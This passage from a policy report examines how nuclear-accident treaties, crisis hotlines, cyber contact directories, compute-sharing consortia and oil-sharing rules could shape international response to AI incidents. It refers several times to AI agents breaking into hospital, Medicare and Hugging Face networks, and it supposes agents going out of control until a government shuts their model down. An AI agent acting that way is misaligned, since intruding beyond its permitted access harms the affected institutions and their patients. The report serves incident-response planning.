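The steps for getting help are in the Centre for International Law's *1986 Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident* (1986):

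1. The affected country asks another party or the IAEA for help, wherever the accident began. Again, contact points must be available continuously.
2. It describes the help it needs. If it can't, it works this out with the country that may provide it.
3. The IAEA forwards a request to countries that may have suitable experts or equipment, and coordinates their help if the affected country wants it to.
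4. Each country asked must promptly say whether it can help and on what terms.
5. The affected country directs the work on its territory, while the helpers' own supervisor stays in charge of their staff and equipment.

A party therefore has to answer a request, but it doesn't have to help. Parties are asked under the treaty to tell the IAEA in advance which experts and equipment they could send, and at what price, so that useful answers are more likely. The IAEA later expanded this into a standing register, the Response and Assistance Network (RANET), where around 40 countries have listed capabilities such as aerial radiation surveys and medical care.

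The treaty also settles questions that lawyers might otherwise argue about during an emergency. Helpers may work for free or ask for repayment, and they should consider the needs of developing countries and where the accident originated. The affected country gives foreign staff legal immunity for their work, returns their equipment and, with some exceptions, promises not to sue them for damage they cause while helping. (A government can opt out of the immunity and liability rules when it joins.)

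In the hospital case, the helper might also be the company whose agent caused the outage. The nuclear wording would work fairly well here because it protects only the help itself. Country B could not sue the company's engineers for accidentally deleting a file during the repair, but it could still seek compensation for the original break-in.

### Goiânia, Fukushima and Ukraine

Brazil used the Assistance Convention seven months after it took effect. On 13 September 1987, two people looking for scrap metal took a radioactive source from a cancer-treatment machine in an abandoned clinic in the city of Goiânia. The source later broke open, and fragments of it ended up in several family homes. The IAEA's *The Radiological Accident in Goiania* (1988) describes the accident as the first test of the agency's role under the treaty.

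According to the IAEA's *Radiation sources*, the agency arranged for American medical experts and for monitoring equipment from France, West Germany, Hungary, Israel, the Netherlands and Britain. Argentina, the Soviet Union and four of the countries that helped through the IAEA also sent experts and equipment directly to Brazil. The treaty allows both routes, but Brazil had to manage two streams of help at once. Brazilians did most of the work. More than 700 workers took part, and a monitoring station in a stadium screened over 112,000 people. It found that 249 of them had been contaminated, and four people died.

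The most harmful delay came before anyone asked for help. For 15 days after the theft, nobody recognised that the sick people had radiation poisoning, and no treaty could have shortened that delay. Once a doctor suspected it, a physicist with a detector confirmed it the next day. Staff at country B's hospital would have no comparable instrument for showing that an AI agent had been in their network.

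Japan faced a much larger accident in March 2011, when an earthquake and tsunami cut power to the Fukushima Daiichi plant and three reactors melted down. Japan was in contact with the IAEA from the first day, but the agency's head, Yukiya Amano, complained publicly that he lacked detailed information and flew to Tokyo within a week. The IAEA could pass on little more than Japan gave it. Foreign governments drew their own conclusions, and on 16 March the United States told its citizens to stay 80 kilometres from the plant, when Japan had evacuated people within 20 kilometres.

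Most foreign help at Fukushima also bypassed the IAEA's network. American forces were already stationed in Japan, and American specialists measured fallout from the air by direct arrangement with the Japanese government. The IAEA sent smaller monitoring teams. Japan reasonably turned first to an ally it worked with every day, but a country without one would have needed the register more. After the accident, IAEA members asked the agency to analyse future emergencies and forecast how they might develop, as well as pass on reports. An AI contact point that could only forward a company's message would have the same weakness as the IAEA in 2011.

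The longest use of the assistance system has been in Ukraine. Russian troops seized the Chernobyl site in February 2022 and the Zaporizhzhia plant, Europe's largest nuclear plant, in March. Ukraine reported regularly to the IAEA and asked for help. By 2025, other countries had sent radiation monitors, generators and other equipment through the agency in more than 100 deliveries. IAEA staff have been stationed at Zaporizhzhia since September 2022. The help began before any major release of radiation, which shows that governments can use the system to prevent an accident.

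The IAEA could not remove the Russian soldiers from the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant, and the occupation made it unclear which state had to report an accident there. The Notification Convention places that duty on the state with jurisdiction or control over a plant, but Ukraine had the legal claim to Zaporizhzhia while Russia had physical control. AI agents could cause similar confusion without a war, because a company in one country may build an agent that a customer in a second country runs on servers in a third. An AI treaty would need to name one government that must report first, even if others later share responsibility.

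### The lines between Moscow and Washington

Hotlines have to work when each side may suspect the other of an attack. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, messages between the Soviet and American leaders took hours to transmit and translate. The two governments set up a direct line the next year. It used teleprinters rather than telephones, so each leader could study a written message before replying.

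The American and Soviet leaders both used the hotline between Washington and Moscow during the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967. The Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, sent the first message on the morning the war began. Three days later, Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the USS *Liberty*, and President Lyndon Johnson used the line to tell Kosygin that the American aircraft heading for the area were only going to investigate. Soviet commanders could easily have misread those flights. The United States used the line again during the 1973 Arab-Israeli war, according to War on the Rocks.

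In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, one in the State Department and the other in the Soviet defence ministry. Officials staff them around the clock and exchange messages that arms control agreements require, such as notice of missile launches. Under New START, a treaty limiting nuclear weapons, the United States and Russia sent each other more than 25,000 notifications before Russia suspended its participation in 2023. The treaty expired in February 2026, which left the centres with less to do because their regular messages depend on such agreements.

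### Unanswered calls to Beijing

The record between the American and Chinese militaries is much worse. Rush Doshi, a former White House official, says Chinese officials did not answer when an American surveillance plane collided with a Chinese fighter in 2001, or when a Chinese balloon crossed the United States in 2023. In Mint's *US and China pursue guardrails to stop AI rivalry from spiralling*, he says the main question about an AI hotline is whether China would use it. The military telephone link dates only from 2008, so the Americans must have tried other channels in 2001.

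In the clearer 2023 case, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin tried to reach his Chinese counterpart on that link, which the two countries had created for crises, but the Chinese military did not connect the call, according to Kimmel's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*. China's defence ministry later said that the United States, by shooting down the Chinese balloon, had failed to create the right atmosphere for a conversation. China had evidently decided not to talk, so better equipment would have made no difference.

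Beijing also cut contacts deliberately in August 2022, because Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, had visited Taiwan. Accounts differ on what it cut. UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication* describes a suspended hotline, while Kimmel lists military and law enforcement dialogues and climate talks. The two countries agreed to restore military contacts in November 2023, but exchanges remained limited. When their defence ministers agreed in autumn 2025 to set up channels for calming disputes, Hürriyet Daily News' *US seeks to reboot military channels with China* noted that such channels had existed for years and had sometimes fallen out of use.

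US and Chinese officials met again in Washington on 2 and 3 November 2026 to discuss crisis communication. Diário de Notícias' *China e EUA acordam reforçar comunicação militar para reduzir riscos de conflito* and UA.News both call this the working group's first meeting. China's defence ministry calls it the fourth, according to Global Times' *Chinese and US defense establishments maintain coordination on dialogues at different levels*. The Chinese count is more plausible because officials held crisis communication talks under a very similar name in October 2020. But four meetings in six years would give the participants little practice in working together. The Pentagon said, without giving details, that the two sides had discussed additional channels and faster ways to exchange information.

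In a speech published by the US Department of War, an official said that Washington wants military communication to endure "regardless of broader strategic dynamics". China's behaviour in 2022 and 2023 suggests that it sees communication as part of those dynamics and as something it can withdraw to show displeasure. China could cut off an AI channel for the same reason after a dispute over Taiwan or chip exports.

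### Routine lines and emergency lines

The risk reduction centres have an advantage over a line kept for emergencies because their staff use them routinely. When a launch notice arrives, the officer on duty knows what it is, whom to send it to and what to reply, and nobody has to decide whether to talk to the other country. If a message doesn't arrive, the staff soon notice. Answering a crisis line that has been silent for months is a political decision, and a junior officer may not dare to pick up before knowing what the leadership wants to say. This may explain part of China's silence, though not its refusal in 2023.

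Routine contact can still break down. The American and Chinese militaries hold regular talks on safety at sea and in the air, and met in Hawaii in May 2026 and in Shanghai in November, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). They reviewed how each side had followed the rules for close encounters and chose topics for 2027. But Beijing had cancelled talks in this series, among others, in 2022. Russia stopped sharing routine information about its armed forces in 2023, despite its commitments under the Vienna Document, a European agreement on military transparency.

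A line can also work when it is rarely used for ordinary business, as the leaders' line did in 1967. Its operators tested it constantly, but Johnson and Kosygin had never exchanged messages on it. Both men did, however, remember how close their countries had recently come to war over Cuba. Chinese officials' reluctance also comes from a worry that reliable crisis lines would make it safer for American ships and aircraft to operate close to China's coast. There are too few cases to separate the effect of routine traffic from the effects of these political differences.

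Even so, an AI channel would be more dependable if officials used it every week. They could notify each other of small intrusions by AI agents or flaws in widely used software. A warning about a serious incident would then go to people who already knew the format and each other's names, and sending it would not look like an accusation or an admission of a crisis. The difficulty is finding information useful enough to read but not too sensitive to share with a rival.

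### Lines for cyber incidents

In 2013 the United States and Russia agreed to add cyber incidents to the messages they already exchanged routinely through the risk reduction centres. They also set up a telephone line between senior security officials in the White House and the Kremlin, and arranged for their computer emergency teams to exchange technical information about malicious software.

The best-known use came on 31 October 2016, when Barack Obama warned Vladimir Putin about interference in the American election. War on the Rocks describes this as a use of the hotline, but according to press reports from the time, the message went through the risk reduction centres and Russia's reply was noncommittal. The message arrived quickly, but hackers had already stolen and leaked Democratic Party emails. It is hard to know whether the warning deterred anything worse in the eight days before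 the vote. The episode is a poor test of an accident channel because the United States believed that the Russian government was responsible for the interference and wanted it to stop.

The UN took a broader and simpler approach in May 2024, when it opened a global directory of contact points for cyber incidents. More than 100 countries have joined, and each may name a diplomat and a technical specialist. A government that finds an attack coming from another country can look up the right person there instead of calling the embassy first. Joining is voluntary, and the directory adds no duty to warn or help other countries.

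Such a directory could have shortened the last delay in the Medicare case, when OpenAI's email sat unread. But the directory is for governments, so OpenAI would have had to tell American officials first or use an equivalent list for companies. Adding a contact for AI incidents in each country and each large developer would be fairly cheap, and victims could also use these contacts to ask questions.

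### What AI can borrow

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that compare AI with nuclear technology. Critics of the comparison point out that AI has many civilian uses, changes fast, is hard to detect and is largely in private hands. Hatz replies that the comparison can be useful even where the fields differ, because researchers can learn from why a nuclear policy would fail for AI.

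The administrative provisions of the 1986 nuclear accident conventions would work well for AI, because permanent contact points, permission to send incomplete reports, a register of helpers, and rules on cost and liability depend very little on radiation. Physical transport also matters less for AI, since an engineer can examine logs from another continent.

Secrecy could make assistance harder for AI than for nuclear accidents, though, because an AI developer's logs may reveal how its model works, whereas a borrowed radiation detector reveals almost nothing about the lender's reactors. Hatz cites research by Jeffrey Ding on American help with nuclear safety, which found that sharing more complex technology required closer cooperation and more trust because each side risked exposing sensitive information. The Assistance Convention already limits the use of confidential information to the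 assistance itself. An AI agreement would probably also have to specify who may read the logs, where they may read them and when they must delete their copies.

Detection carries over worst. After Chernobyl, the Soviet Union could not keep the accident secret for long because its neighbours had instruments that measured the fallout. Suppose that admitting an accident costs those responsible *R* in reputation. If they hide it and someone finds out, they lose *R* plus a further penalty *F*. If the chance of discovery is *d*, owning up costs less on average when

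*d* > *R*/(*R* + *F*).

With *R* at 10 and *F* at 40, the threshold is 20 percent. For a large radioactive release near a border, *d* is close to 100 percent, so even a selfish government should report it. For the Medicare breach, which only OpenAI had detected, *d* may have been close to zero. A treaty that only added a duty to report would not change *d*.

Detecting a radioactive release doesn't guarantee that the country responsible will admit it, either. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected ruthenium-106, a radioactive substance that had no natural explanation. Scientists traced it to the southern Urals in Russia, but Russia denied any accident there. The amounts that reached Europe were too small to threaten health, so the release may not have met the treaty's condition for a warning. Other countries still knew that there had been a release and roughly where it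 came from.

Victims of AI incidents can look for the source in their own network records, but these are weaker evidence than the wind and isotope data that help trace a radioactive release. Hugging Face had nothing comparable to that data to show whose agents had broken in. Developers could make the source easier to identify by giving governments technical signatures of their agents' traffic, or by letting an outside auditor search their logs when a victim asks.

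The Notification Convention contains a modest precedent for improving detection. If a party without nuclear activities borders a nuclear state that has not joined the treaty, the IAEA must, on request, study how to set up a radiation monitoring system in that party's territory. The equivalent for AI would be helping countries without major developers to spot foreign AI agents in their hospitals and government portals. Without such help, a treaty copied from the 1986 convention would have obliged Washington to warn Australia in June 2026, but apparently nobody, even at OpenAI, knew there was anything to report.

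## How could computing power be shared in an emergency?

A country that suspects a foreign AI agent is in its hospitals' computer systems may not own enough computers to search for it. Lending computing power is physically simple because the borrower can use chips over a network while they stay in their owner's building. But computing time, unlike oil, cannot be stored. Unless an owner leaves chips idle, a compute reserve is a promise to interrupt other work, so the parties have to agree in advance whose work stops and who pays for the interruption.

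### What the chips would be for

The amount of compute a responder needs varies greatly with the task. If a model's weights fill 2 terabytes, storing them takes 25 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, like Nvidia's widely used H100. With the extra memory needed to run the model, one copy might need about 40 chips. A copy can handle many requests at once, so a hospital network that wanted a strong model to watch for intruders might need only a few dozen chips.

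The scales in this table are rough estimates on the same assumptions.

| Use | Main need | Likely scale |
|---|---|---|
| Running defensive systems | Access to a capable model | Dozens to hundreds of chips |
| Finding and fixing software flaws | Access to a capable model | Dozens of chips, or thousands for a very large amount of code |
| Forensic analysis | Chips close to the records | Dozens for a hospital, thousands for a large developer |
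| Replacing a provider that has been shut down | Many chips and a substitute model | Thousands to tens of thousands |
| Urgent safety research | Many chips and the developer's cooperation | Hundreds to thousands |
| Urgent medical research | Many chips or ordinary supercomputers | Hundreds to thousands |

For the first two uses, a developer could give responders an account on its own service instead of lending hardware. The responders may need permission more than capacity. For example, if a developer normally blocks its model from looking for security flaws, because attackers would want the same help, a hospital's engineers need someone to lift the block for them.

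The usefulness of outside chips for forensic work depends on where the records are. OpenAI's clean-up after its agents' intrusions involved about 50 petabytes of records. Sending that much data over a 10-gigabit-per-second link would take 463 days, so outside chips would be useless unless they were already in or near the same data centre. A hospital network with 20 terabytes of records could send them over the same link in under four and a half hours.

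Replacing a provider is the most demanding use, and extra chips may not be enough. If a government has shut down a model because its agents are out of control, running the same model on someone else's chips would undo the shutdown. The provider's customers would need a different model and would have to adapt their software to it.

### A consortium built in a week

The best precedent for lending compute in an emergency is the COVID-19 High Performance Computing Consortium, which gave researchers free time on supercomputers and cloud services during the pandemic. Brase, Campbell and colleagues, who helped organise it, describe how it was set up in *The Covid-19 High-Performance Computing Consortium* (2022). On 11 and 12 March 2020, IBM began discussing with supercomputer operators how they could help. Government agencies, universities and cloud companies were then making separate offers. On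 17 March, IBM's head of research took the idea of a single pool to the White House. President Trump announced the consortium on 22 March, and its website opened the next day. The first research team applied on 24 March and started work on 26 March.

The founders included IBM, Amazon, Google, Microsoft, the space agency NASA, the Department of Energy and the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of America's academic research. Each accepted a short statement of intent rather than signing a formal legal agreement. Under the statement, each member would provide computing and expertise free of charge, take part at its own risk, hold no other member liable, and not try to influence or restrict the others.

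They also reused the NSF's existing application system, which handled nearly 2,000 requests for supercomputer time a year. Its operators adapted it for the consortium within days. Without it, even very willing companies would probably have needed much longer.

The consortium began with more than 300 petaflops of capacity (a petaflop is a thousand trillion calculations per second). Within several months it had over 600 petaflops and 43 members, including computing centres in Japan, South Korea, Switzerland, Sweden and Britain. Its machines contained more than 50,000 graphics processors, the type of chip on which most AI models run.

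Scientists reviewed each proposal for its likely benefit to the pandemic response, its technical feasibility, its need for high-performance computing, the team's experience and the amount of computing required. A second committee, with members from the organisations lending machines, matched approved projects with suitable systems. The researchers then had to sign an agreement with the machine's owner. This typically took a day or two, faster than the organisers had expected, because staff gave it priority. According to the Department of Energy, 50 projects were active by 15 May, less than eight weeks after the launch.

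The consortium reviewed over 200 proposals and supported more than 115 projects. By the end of 2021, these projects had produced over 70 publications, datasets and other products. One team at the University of Tennessee used computers to screen drug compounds, and laboratory tests then identified three already approved drugs that made live coronavirus less infectious. Engineers at Duke University simulated the airflow in a ventilator shared by several patients, which let them apply for emergency authorisation of the method.

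Brase and colleagues admit the direct, near-term effect on the pandemic was mixed. Projects involving patients had the shortest route to saving lives but were less successful than basic research on the virus. Their teams had less experience with supercomputers, restrictions on patient data hindered their work, and the consortium had few connections with front-line doctors. The organisers concluded they should have brought in health and emergency agencies earlier, with agreements negotiated beforehand.

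People who ran the consortium wrote this account, and it mostly measures success by projects and publications. The consortium's own contribution is also hard to judge, since several members had already offered computing time for COVID-19 research separately. But the account is good evidence that sharing can be arranged quickly, because competing companies and governments that rarely share machines had a working system within two weeks of the first discussions.

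The consortium's speed caused problems, some of them for people outside it. The National Science and Technology Council's *National Strategic Computing Reserve* (2021), a White House blueprint based on the consortium's experience, acknowledges that diverting machines to pandemic research delayed other scientific and engineering projects and put a heavy load on staff. It gives no figure for the delays. Brase and colleagues say that the organisers never connected the members' machines to a common accounting system that would have recorded how they were used. A commercial owner of AI chips would be unlikely to accept that, because it would have no usage records to bill from.

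The consortium also supported only open, publishable research. Without formal agreements it couldn't protect trade secrets, which made it less useful to drug companies. The same restriction would rule out most responses to an AI incident. A hospital can't publish its patients' records, and a developer won't publish its agents' logs while attackers could still exploit the flaws the logs reveal.

### The American reserve

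The October 2021 blueprint proposed turning this improvised effort into a standing one, the National Strategic Computing Reserve. The reserve would be a coalition of government, academic and commercial owners of computing power who had agreed in advance to make it available in a crisis. Besides open research, it would support cybersecurity, protection of critical infrastructure and other sensitive work.

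A programme office would write the conditions for starting and stopping the reserve, and a separate federal body would approve its activation. The office could also ask that body to activate the reserve in a case nobody had planned for, an option the World Bank's pandemic insurance lacked. The members would rehearse a crisis together at least once a year. Between emergencies, the office would keep its application process running and negotiate agreements with agencies that might need help.

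The National Science and Technology Council estimated that the office would cost $2 million a year and the software connecting the members' machines another $2 million. The main expense would be extra computing capacity. The Council recommended that members have 20 percent more than they needed for normal work, based on the experience of agencies with similar schemes, so an agency that spent $100 million a year on computing would spend another $20 million. Its researchers could use the extra machines in quiet years but would give up a much larger share of the whole system during an emergency. This is a sensible bargain for a public laboratory, but an AI company would want to know how much revenue it would lose.

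The reserve has progressed slowly. The government set up a pilot office, and on 21 August 2024 it brought together 20 experts, mainly from government agencies, for a discussion exercise. *National Strategic Computing Reserve Tabletop Exercise After Action Report* (Cohen and Patel, 2024) describes two scenarios, a huge leak of liquefied natural gas in Chesapeake Bay and an eruption of Mount Rainier, neither of which involved a cyberattack or an AI system.

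Almost three years after the blueprint, participants still disagreed about what the reserve was for. They pointed out that the Federal Emergency Management Agency has over a dozen emergencies in effect at any time, more than the reserve could respond to. They were also unsure whether it should support research, such as predicting the effects of volcanic ash on the atmosphere, or urgent operations, such as planning evacuation routes.

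Participants thought agencies could solve the technical problems of sharing fairly quickly if they made the effort. Getting legal authority was harder, because it could take months even in a crisis and might require a new law or an order from the president. Some agencies must publish their data while others must keep theirs private, so two willing agencies might not be allowed to work together. Cohen and Patel recommend establishing the legal authority before a crisis, and describe the reserve as "not yet an operational entity".

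A second meeting followed in March 2025. Its *DECIDE Workshop Report* (2025) still refers to the reserve as a "vision". NITRD, the federal programme that coordinates computing research, lists no later activity for the pilot office, and it is unclear whether the office has done anything since. The reserve therefore offers a useful design but no evidence that owners would release their machines when asked. The consortium did give researchers access to computers, although it had almost no design.

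### Giving images and contracting aircraft

Two older arrangements show how owners can pledge equipment that they normally use for something else. Under the International Charter on Space and Major Disasters, member agencies have voluntarily given disaster responders free satellite images since November 2000. The European and French space agencies founded the charter, and its members now include agencies from the United States, China, Russia and India.

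A national disaster agency registered as an authorised user can call a duty desk at any hour. The operator checks the caller's identity and passes the request to an on-call specialist, who confirms that the disaster qualifies and works out which satellites could photograph the area. The space agencies then take new images or search their archives, and a project manager gets the results to the people who need them. The Charter covers natural and technological disasters but excludes wars. Users had activated it about 800 times by early 2023, so its staff get regular practice.

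The United States created the Civil Reserve Air Fleet in the early 1950s. Under its contracts, American airlines pledge aircraft and crews for military transport in an emergency. In return, they become eligible for the Defense Department's ordinary passenger and cargo business, which earns them money in years without an emergency. After activation, the airlines still operate their own aircraft, but the military decides where they go and pays for the flights.

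Activation has three stages, for a regional crisis, a major war and a national mobilisation. An airline normally has 24 hours to make its aircraft available in the first two stages and 48 hours in the third. The government has activated the fleet only three times, for the Gulf War in 1990–91, the invasion of Iraq in 2003 and the evacuation of Afghanistan in August 2021. In 2021 it called up 18 aircraft from six airlines to carry evacuees onward from bases outside Afghanistan.

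The difference in payment makes sense because the owners give up different amounts. A satellite passes over a flooded region anyway, and an agency can copy a finished image for almost nothing. An airline that sends a plane to a military base has to cancel flights and deal with unhappy passengers. Chips are much more like aircraft, since a chip searching a hospital's records can't serve a paying customer at the same time.

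A compute arrangement could still borrow from both. Developers could give registered users free access to models for small defensive tasks, as space agencies do with images, because a few dozen chips would be a minor cost to any large company. For thousands of chips, governments would probably have to offer something in return, as they do for the air fleet, such as preference in public cloud contracts. The Charter has also kept American, Chinese and Russian agencies working together, which is a political advantage. That may be harder to repeat with AI, because an advanced model reveals far more about its provider's technology than a satellite image of a flood does.

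### From the first call to the final bill

Suppose the agent in the hospital case has spread to hospitals across country B. The country belongs to a compute arrangement with five members that each own 100,000 chips. Each has pledged 5 percent, or 5,000 chips, so the reserve totals 25,000.

Country B's health ministry calls the duty desk and says it needs to search 20 terabytes of hospital records and run a defensive model for two weeks. The ministry shouldn't have to work out how many chips that takes, because most of the people who would know are at the duty desk.

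The duty officer then calls the ministry back on a number registered in advance, because an intruder who controlled the ministry's email could otherwise ask for chips or for the results of the investigation. A technical specialist checks that the task is defensive and that the ministry has the right to look at the records.

The specialist then decides that 20 copies of the model would be enough, at 40 chips each, plus 1,000 chips to search the records. The total is 1,800 chips, about 7 percent of the reserve. One member could supply them all, and probably should, since each extra site would need its own security checks. Chips in five distant data centres can run separate copies of a model or search different records, but training a large model across them would be much slower because the chips need to exchange data constantly.

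The owner must now free the chips by stopping the work running on them. Training jobs are the easiest to interrupt, because engineers save their progress regularly and can resume from the last save. Stopping a service that customers are using is harder. Cloud companies already sell some capacity at a discount on condition that they can take it back at short notice, which is two minutes in Amazon's case. They could therefore free part of the capacity they pledged without breaking any contracts.

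If the model isn't already at the chosen site, sending its two terabytes there would take about 27 minutes over a link running at a full 10 gigabits per second. Sending copies to all five members over the same link would take about two and a quarter hours. The researchers who used the COVID-19 consortium waited a day or two for accounts and paperwork, even though the staff were hurrying. Negotiators would therefore save far more time by approving users and security rules beforehand than by buying faster links.

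During the work, the owner's staff run the machines and the ministry directs the investigation. The nuclear Assistance Convention divides roles between foreign helpers and the state they assist in a similar way. The software should record who uses the chips and for what. If the job grows beyond the original request, the ministry goes back to the duty desk.

After two weeks, the owner deletes its copies of the hospital records, gives the ministry the results, and restarts the jobs it interrupted. The arrangement needs an end date from the start because an AI incident may have no clear end. Participants in the 2024 exercise recommended telling users at the outset that support would be temporary, and some wanted a plan for moving work that had to continue onto ordinary funding.

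OpenAI reportedly spent more than $500,000 a day on around 7,000 chips, or about $71 per chip per day. At that rate, the ministry's 1,800 chips would cost roughly $1.8 million for two weeks, and the entire reserve would cost that much every day. A rich country could pay the ministry's bill without much trouble. For a poor one, the members might agree to share the cost, or the developer responsible for the incident could pay.

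### Security, software and contracts

Sending a model's weights to other data centres gives thieves more places to steal them from, perhaps while staff are distracted by the original incident. Such a theft could itself require an international response under the escalation criteria that Gomez and colleagues propose. A developer should therefore normally run the model in its own data centres and give responders access over the network. A victim that can't send its records abroad could instead use an open-weight model. It may be less capable, but its weights are already public, so nobody has to protect them from theft.

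The borrower, by contrast, worries that hospital records on a foreign company's servers may be open to that company's staff, or to its government under a court order. Encryption that keeps data unreadable to the owner of the machine can reduce this risk, but both sides would have to test it before relying on it. Even with encryption, they would need permission under country B's privacy law.

Incompatible software could also waste several days. Programs written for Nvidia's chips don't automatically run on Google's or Huawei's, and even two clusters of identical chips may have different tools for starting jobs and storing data. The COVID-19 consortium handled this partly by letting researchers request systems they already knew. Each member of an AI arrangement could keep the same few defensive programs ready on its machines and run them in the arrangement's regular exercises.

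Contracts with customers limit how many chips an owner can pledge. A cloud company may own 100,000 chips but have rented almost all of them to an AI developer for several years. If it pledged 5,000 chips without telling the developer, it would have to break one of the two commitments in an emergency. New rental contracts could allow the owner to interrupt service in an emergency and set the compensation. Members could also count only the chips they can recall toward their pledges, and report that number regularly. Even with a well-drafted contract, owners would still be tempted to hold back chips in a crisis, when they are most valuable.

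### Export controls

American law now adds an obstacle that the COVID-19 consortium never faced. A rule on remote access to advanced chips, which took effect on 19 November 2026, is meant to stop restricted companies from getting around export controls by renting compute in other countries, according to the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026).

The rule applies when a data centre provides large amounts of computing power to companies that are headquartered, or whose parent is headquartered, in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. Anyone who supplies advanced American chips to such a data centre, knowing about this use, needs a licence. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of a chip's speed. TechCrunch calculated that this equals about 750 Nvidia H100 or H200 chips, as reported in The Vanguard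 USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

By that measure, the 25,000 chips in the example would be about 33 times the threshold, and a single member's pledge would be more than six times. Spreading the work among several members might not keep it below the threshold. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that the threshold also covers separate data centres connected to work as a single pooled resource, which fairly describes a compute reserve.

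National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) points out that chips already installed abroad can also need new authorisation if their owner starts using them for restricted customers, and that the rule covers access through an intermediary. A data centre in Japan would therefore need a licence before lending 2,000 American chips to a Chinese hospital company after an AI attack, even if the request went through an Australian agency.

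WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes an exception for systems that only recommend products or content to customers. At least above the threshold, it is therefore easier to provide remote computing power for an online shop's recommendations than for a hospital's defences. WilmerHale also questions whether the Commerce Department has the legal authority for every part of the rule, since Congress has not passed a bill that would expressly give it power over remote access.

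The threshold still allows for sharing in smaller emergencies. At 40 chips per copy, 750 chips could run 18 copies of the example model, enough for a good deal of defensive work. The rule concerns companies, and it is less clear how it would apply to a public hospital or a ministry. It covers hardware outside the United States, so lending chips in an American data centre might raise different questions. A lawyer would need time to answer these questions, which is a reason to ask them before an emergency.

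Besides China, the restricted list in Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) includes Haiti, Lebanon and the Democratic Republic of the Congo, which are more likely to need help than to provide it. The rule also requires data centres abroad to tell their suppliers who owns and controls their customers. Checking who owns an unfamiliar customer could take days during an emergency, so it would help to register likely users in advance.

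The rule also restricts where members can build a reserve. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the recipient or its parent is headquartered in the United States and the supplier files monthly reports. Exports to the United Arab Emirates have a separate licensing requirement. A Malaysian company would therefore need American permission to buy chips for an emergency pool, while an American cloud company in Malaysia could use the exemption. This may make it easier for countries to rely on American companies in a crisis, even if they hoped to depend on them less.

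However, Holland & Knight notes that the rule also removed an earlier, never-enforced control on exporting the weights of advanced models. That makes it legally simpler to send a model to a foreign responder's own machines, though it doesn't protect the model from theft.

An emergency licence, issued beforehand and valid only after an agreed activation, would solve much of the problem. It could limit the number of chips and days, and require the lender to keep records for American officials. The Commerce Department is accepting comments on the rule until 19 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), so governments and cloud companies can ask for such a licence. The US government might well refuse to include China, but it would have much less reason to refuse a licence for hospitals in Haiti.

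### Emergency lending and permanent pools

Many governments are already trying to share compute, but mostly to give their researchers and companies regular access to it. In a permanent pool, members buy or rent machines together and divide the computing time among their users. Emergency lending temporarily takes machines away from those users. A country can belong to a large pool and still have no way to get extra chips during an attack.

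The American National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource is a permanent pool of computing, data and models. Its pilot began in 2024, and NSF has since funded an operations centre to connect the organisations that provide these resources, run a national portal and train users. The pool is meant for research rather than emergencies, but this kind of organisation let the COVID-19 consortium start in a week, and an emergency procedure could use the same portal and staff.

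EuroHPC, through which the European Union and its partner countries buy and run supercomputers, is the clearest example of an international pool with an emergency clause. Its governing board can grant special access in emergencies and crises. But the clause covers only time on EuroHPC's own machines. It doesn't oblige private cloud companies to release chips, and it gives countries outside the group no right to receive help.

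Plans for countries without leading AI developers, often called middle powers, have focused on permanent access to computing power. The UN's advisory body on AI proposed a global fund in 2024 that would help poorer countries get computing power, data and training. Supporters of a "CERN for AI", named after the European physics laboratory, want countries to build a shared research centre. Neither idea, in its usual form, requires chips to be released when a member has an emergency. The regional crisis hubs and shared forensic facilities that Wilkinson and colleagues suggest are closer to emergency lending, but the proposal doesn't specify how many chips they would have or who would have to supply them.

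A middle-power pool could add an emergency clause fairly cheaply. Its members could agree to make 5 percent of their chips available for recall in an emergency, approve each other's health and cyber agencies as users, and practise moving a computing job from one country to another. They would still lack access to the most capable closed models, which belong to companies elsewhere. For the hospitals in country B, an agreement with one of those companies for 40 chips' worth of model access could be more useful than several thousand chips in a neighbour's data centre.

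## What happened when facilities for sharing oil and money were called on?

Nobody has yet had to take thousands of chips from paying customers to help a foreign hospital, so the best evidence on whether owners would release them comes from arrangements for sharing oil and money. The main oil-importing countries agreed in 1974 on rules for sharing oil in a shortage, but they never used those rules and found a looser method they could agree on instead. The Federal Reserve (the Fed), America's central bank, lent dollars abroad through swap lines in the crises of 2008 and 2020, and these lines worked well for the countries that had them. East Asian governments set up their own arrangement for lending currency in 2000, but turned to other lenders when they needed money.

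### The oil-sharing rules of 1974

In October 1973 Arab oil producers cut output and stopped selling to the United States and some other countries because those countries supported Israel. Importers bid against each other for what was left. Sixteen of them founded the International Energy Agency (IEA) the next year, under a treaty called the *Agreement on an International Energy Program*.

Each member must hold emergency stocks, originally enough to replace 60 days of net oil imports and later 90. Governments can own the oil, set up an agency to hold it, or require oil companies to keep a minimum amount in their tanks. In an emergency, a government that uses the last method lowers the minimum so that companies can sell the difference. According to the IEA (2012), oil held this way can reach buyers very quickly because it is already in the supply chain.

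The treaty also contains a formula for sharing oil. If the members as a group lose supplies equal to at least 7 percent of their normal consumption, each must cut its own consumption by 7 percent, and those with more oil than the formula allows them must supply those with less. At a loss of 12 percent, the required cut rises to 10 percent. A member can also ask for help when it alone is short. Suppose a country normally uses 1 million barrels a day and loses 100,000. It must do without the first 70,000, and the other members supply the remaining 30,000 in proportion to how much oil they use.

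The IEA's oil-sharing measures go ahead unless its governing board votes to stop them. When the permanent staff find that a loss of oil supplies has reached 7 percent, or soon will, a committee of members has 48 hours to meet and another 48 to report. The board then has 48 hours to meet and another 48 to stop the process. Stopping it takes a special majority, so a government that wants to avoid sharing has to persuade others to vote with it. Otherwise, members have 15 days to carry out the measures, and the whole process should take at most 23 days.

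### Why nobody used them

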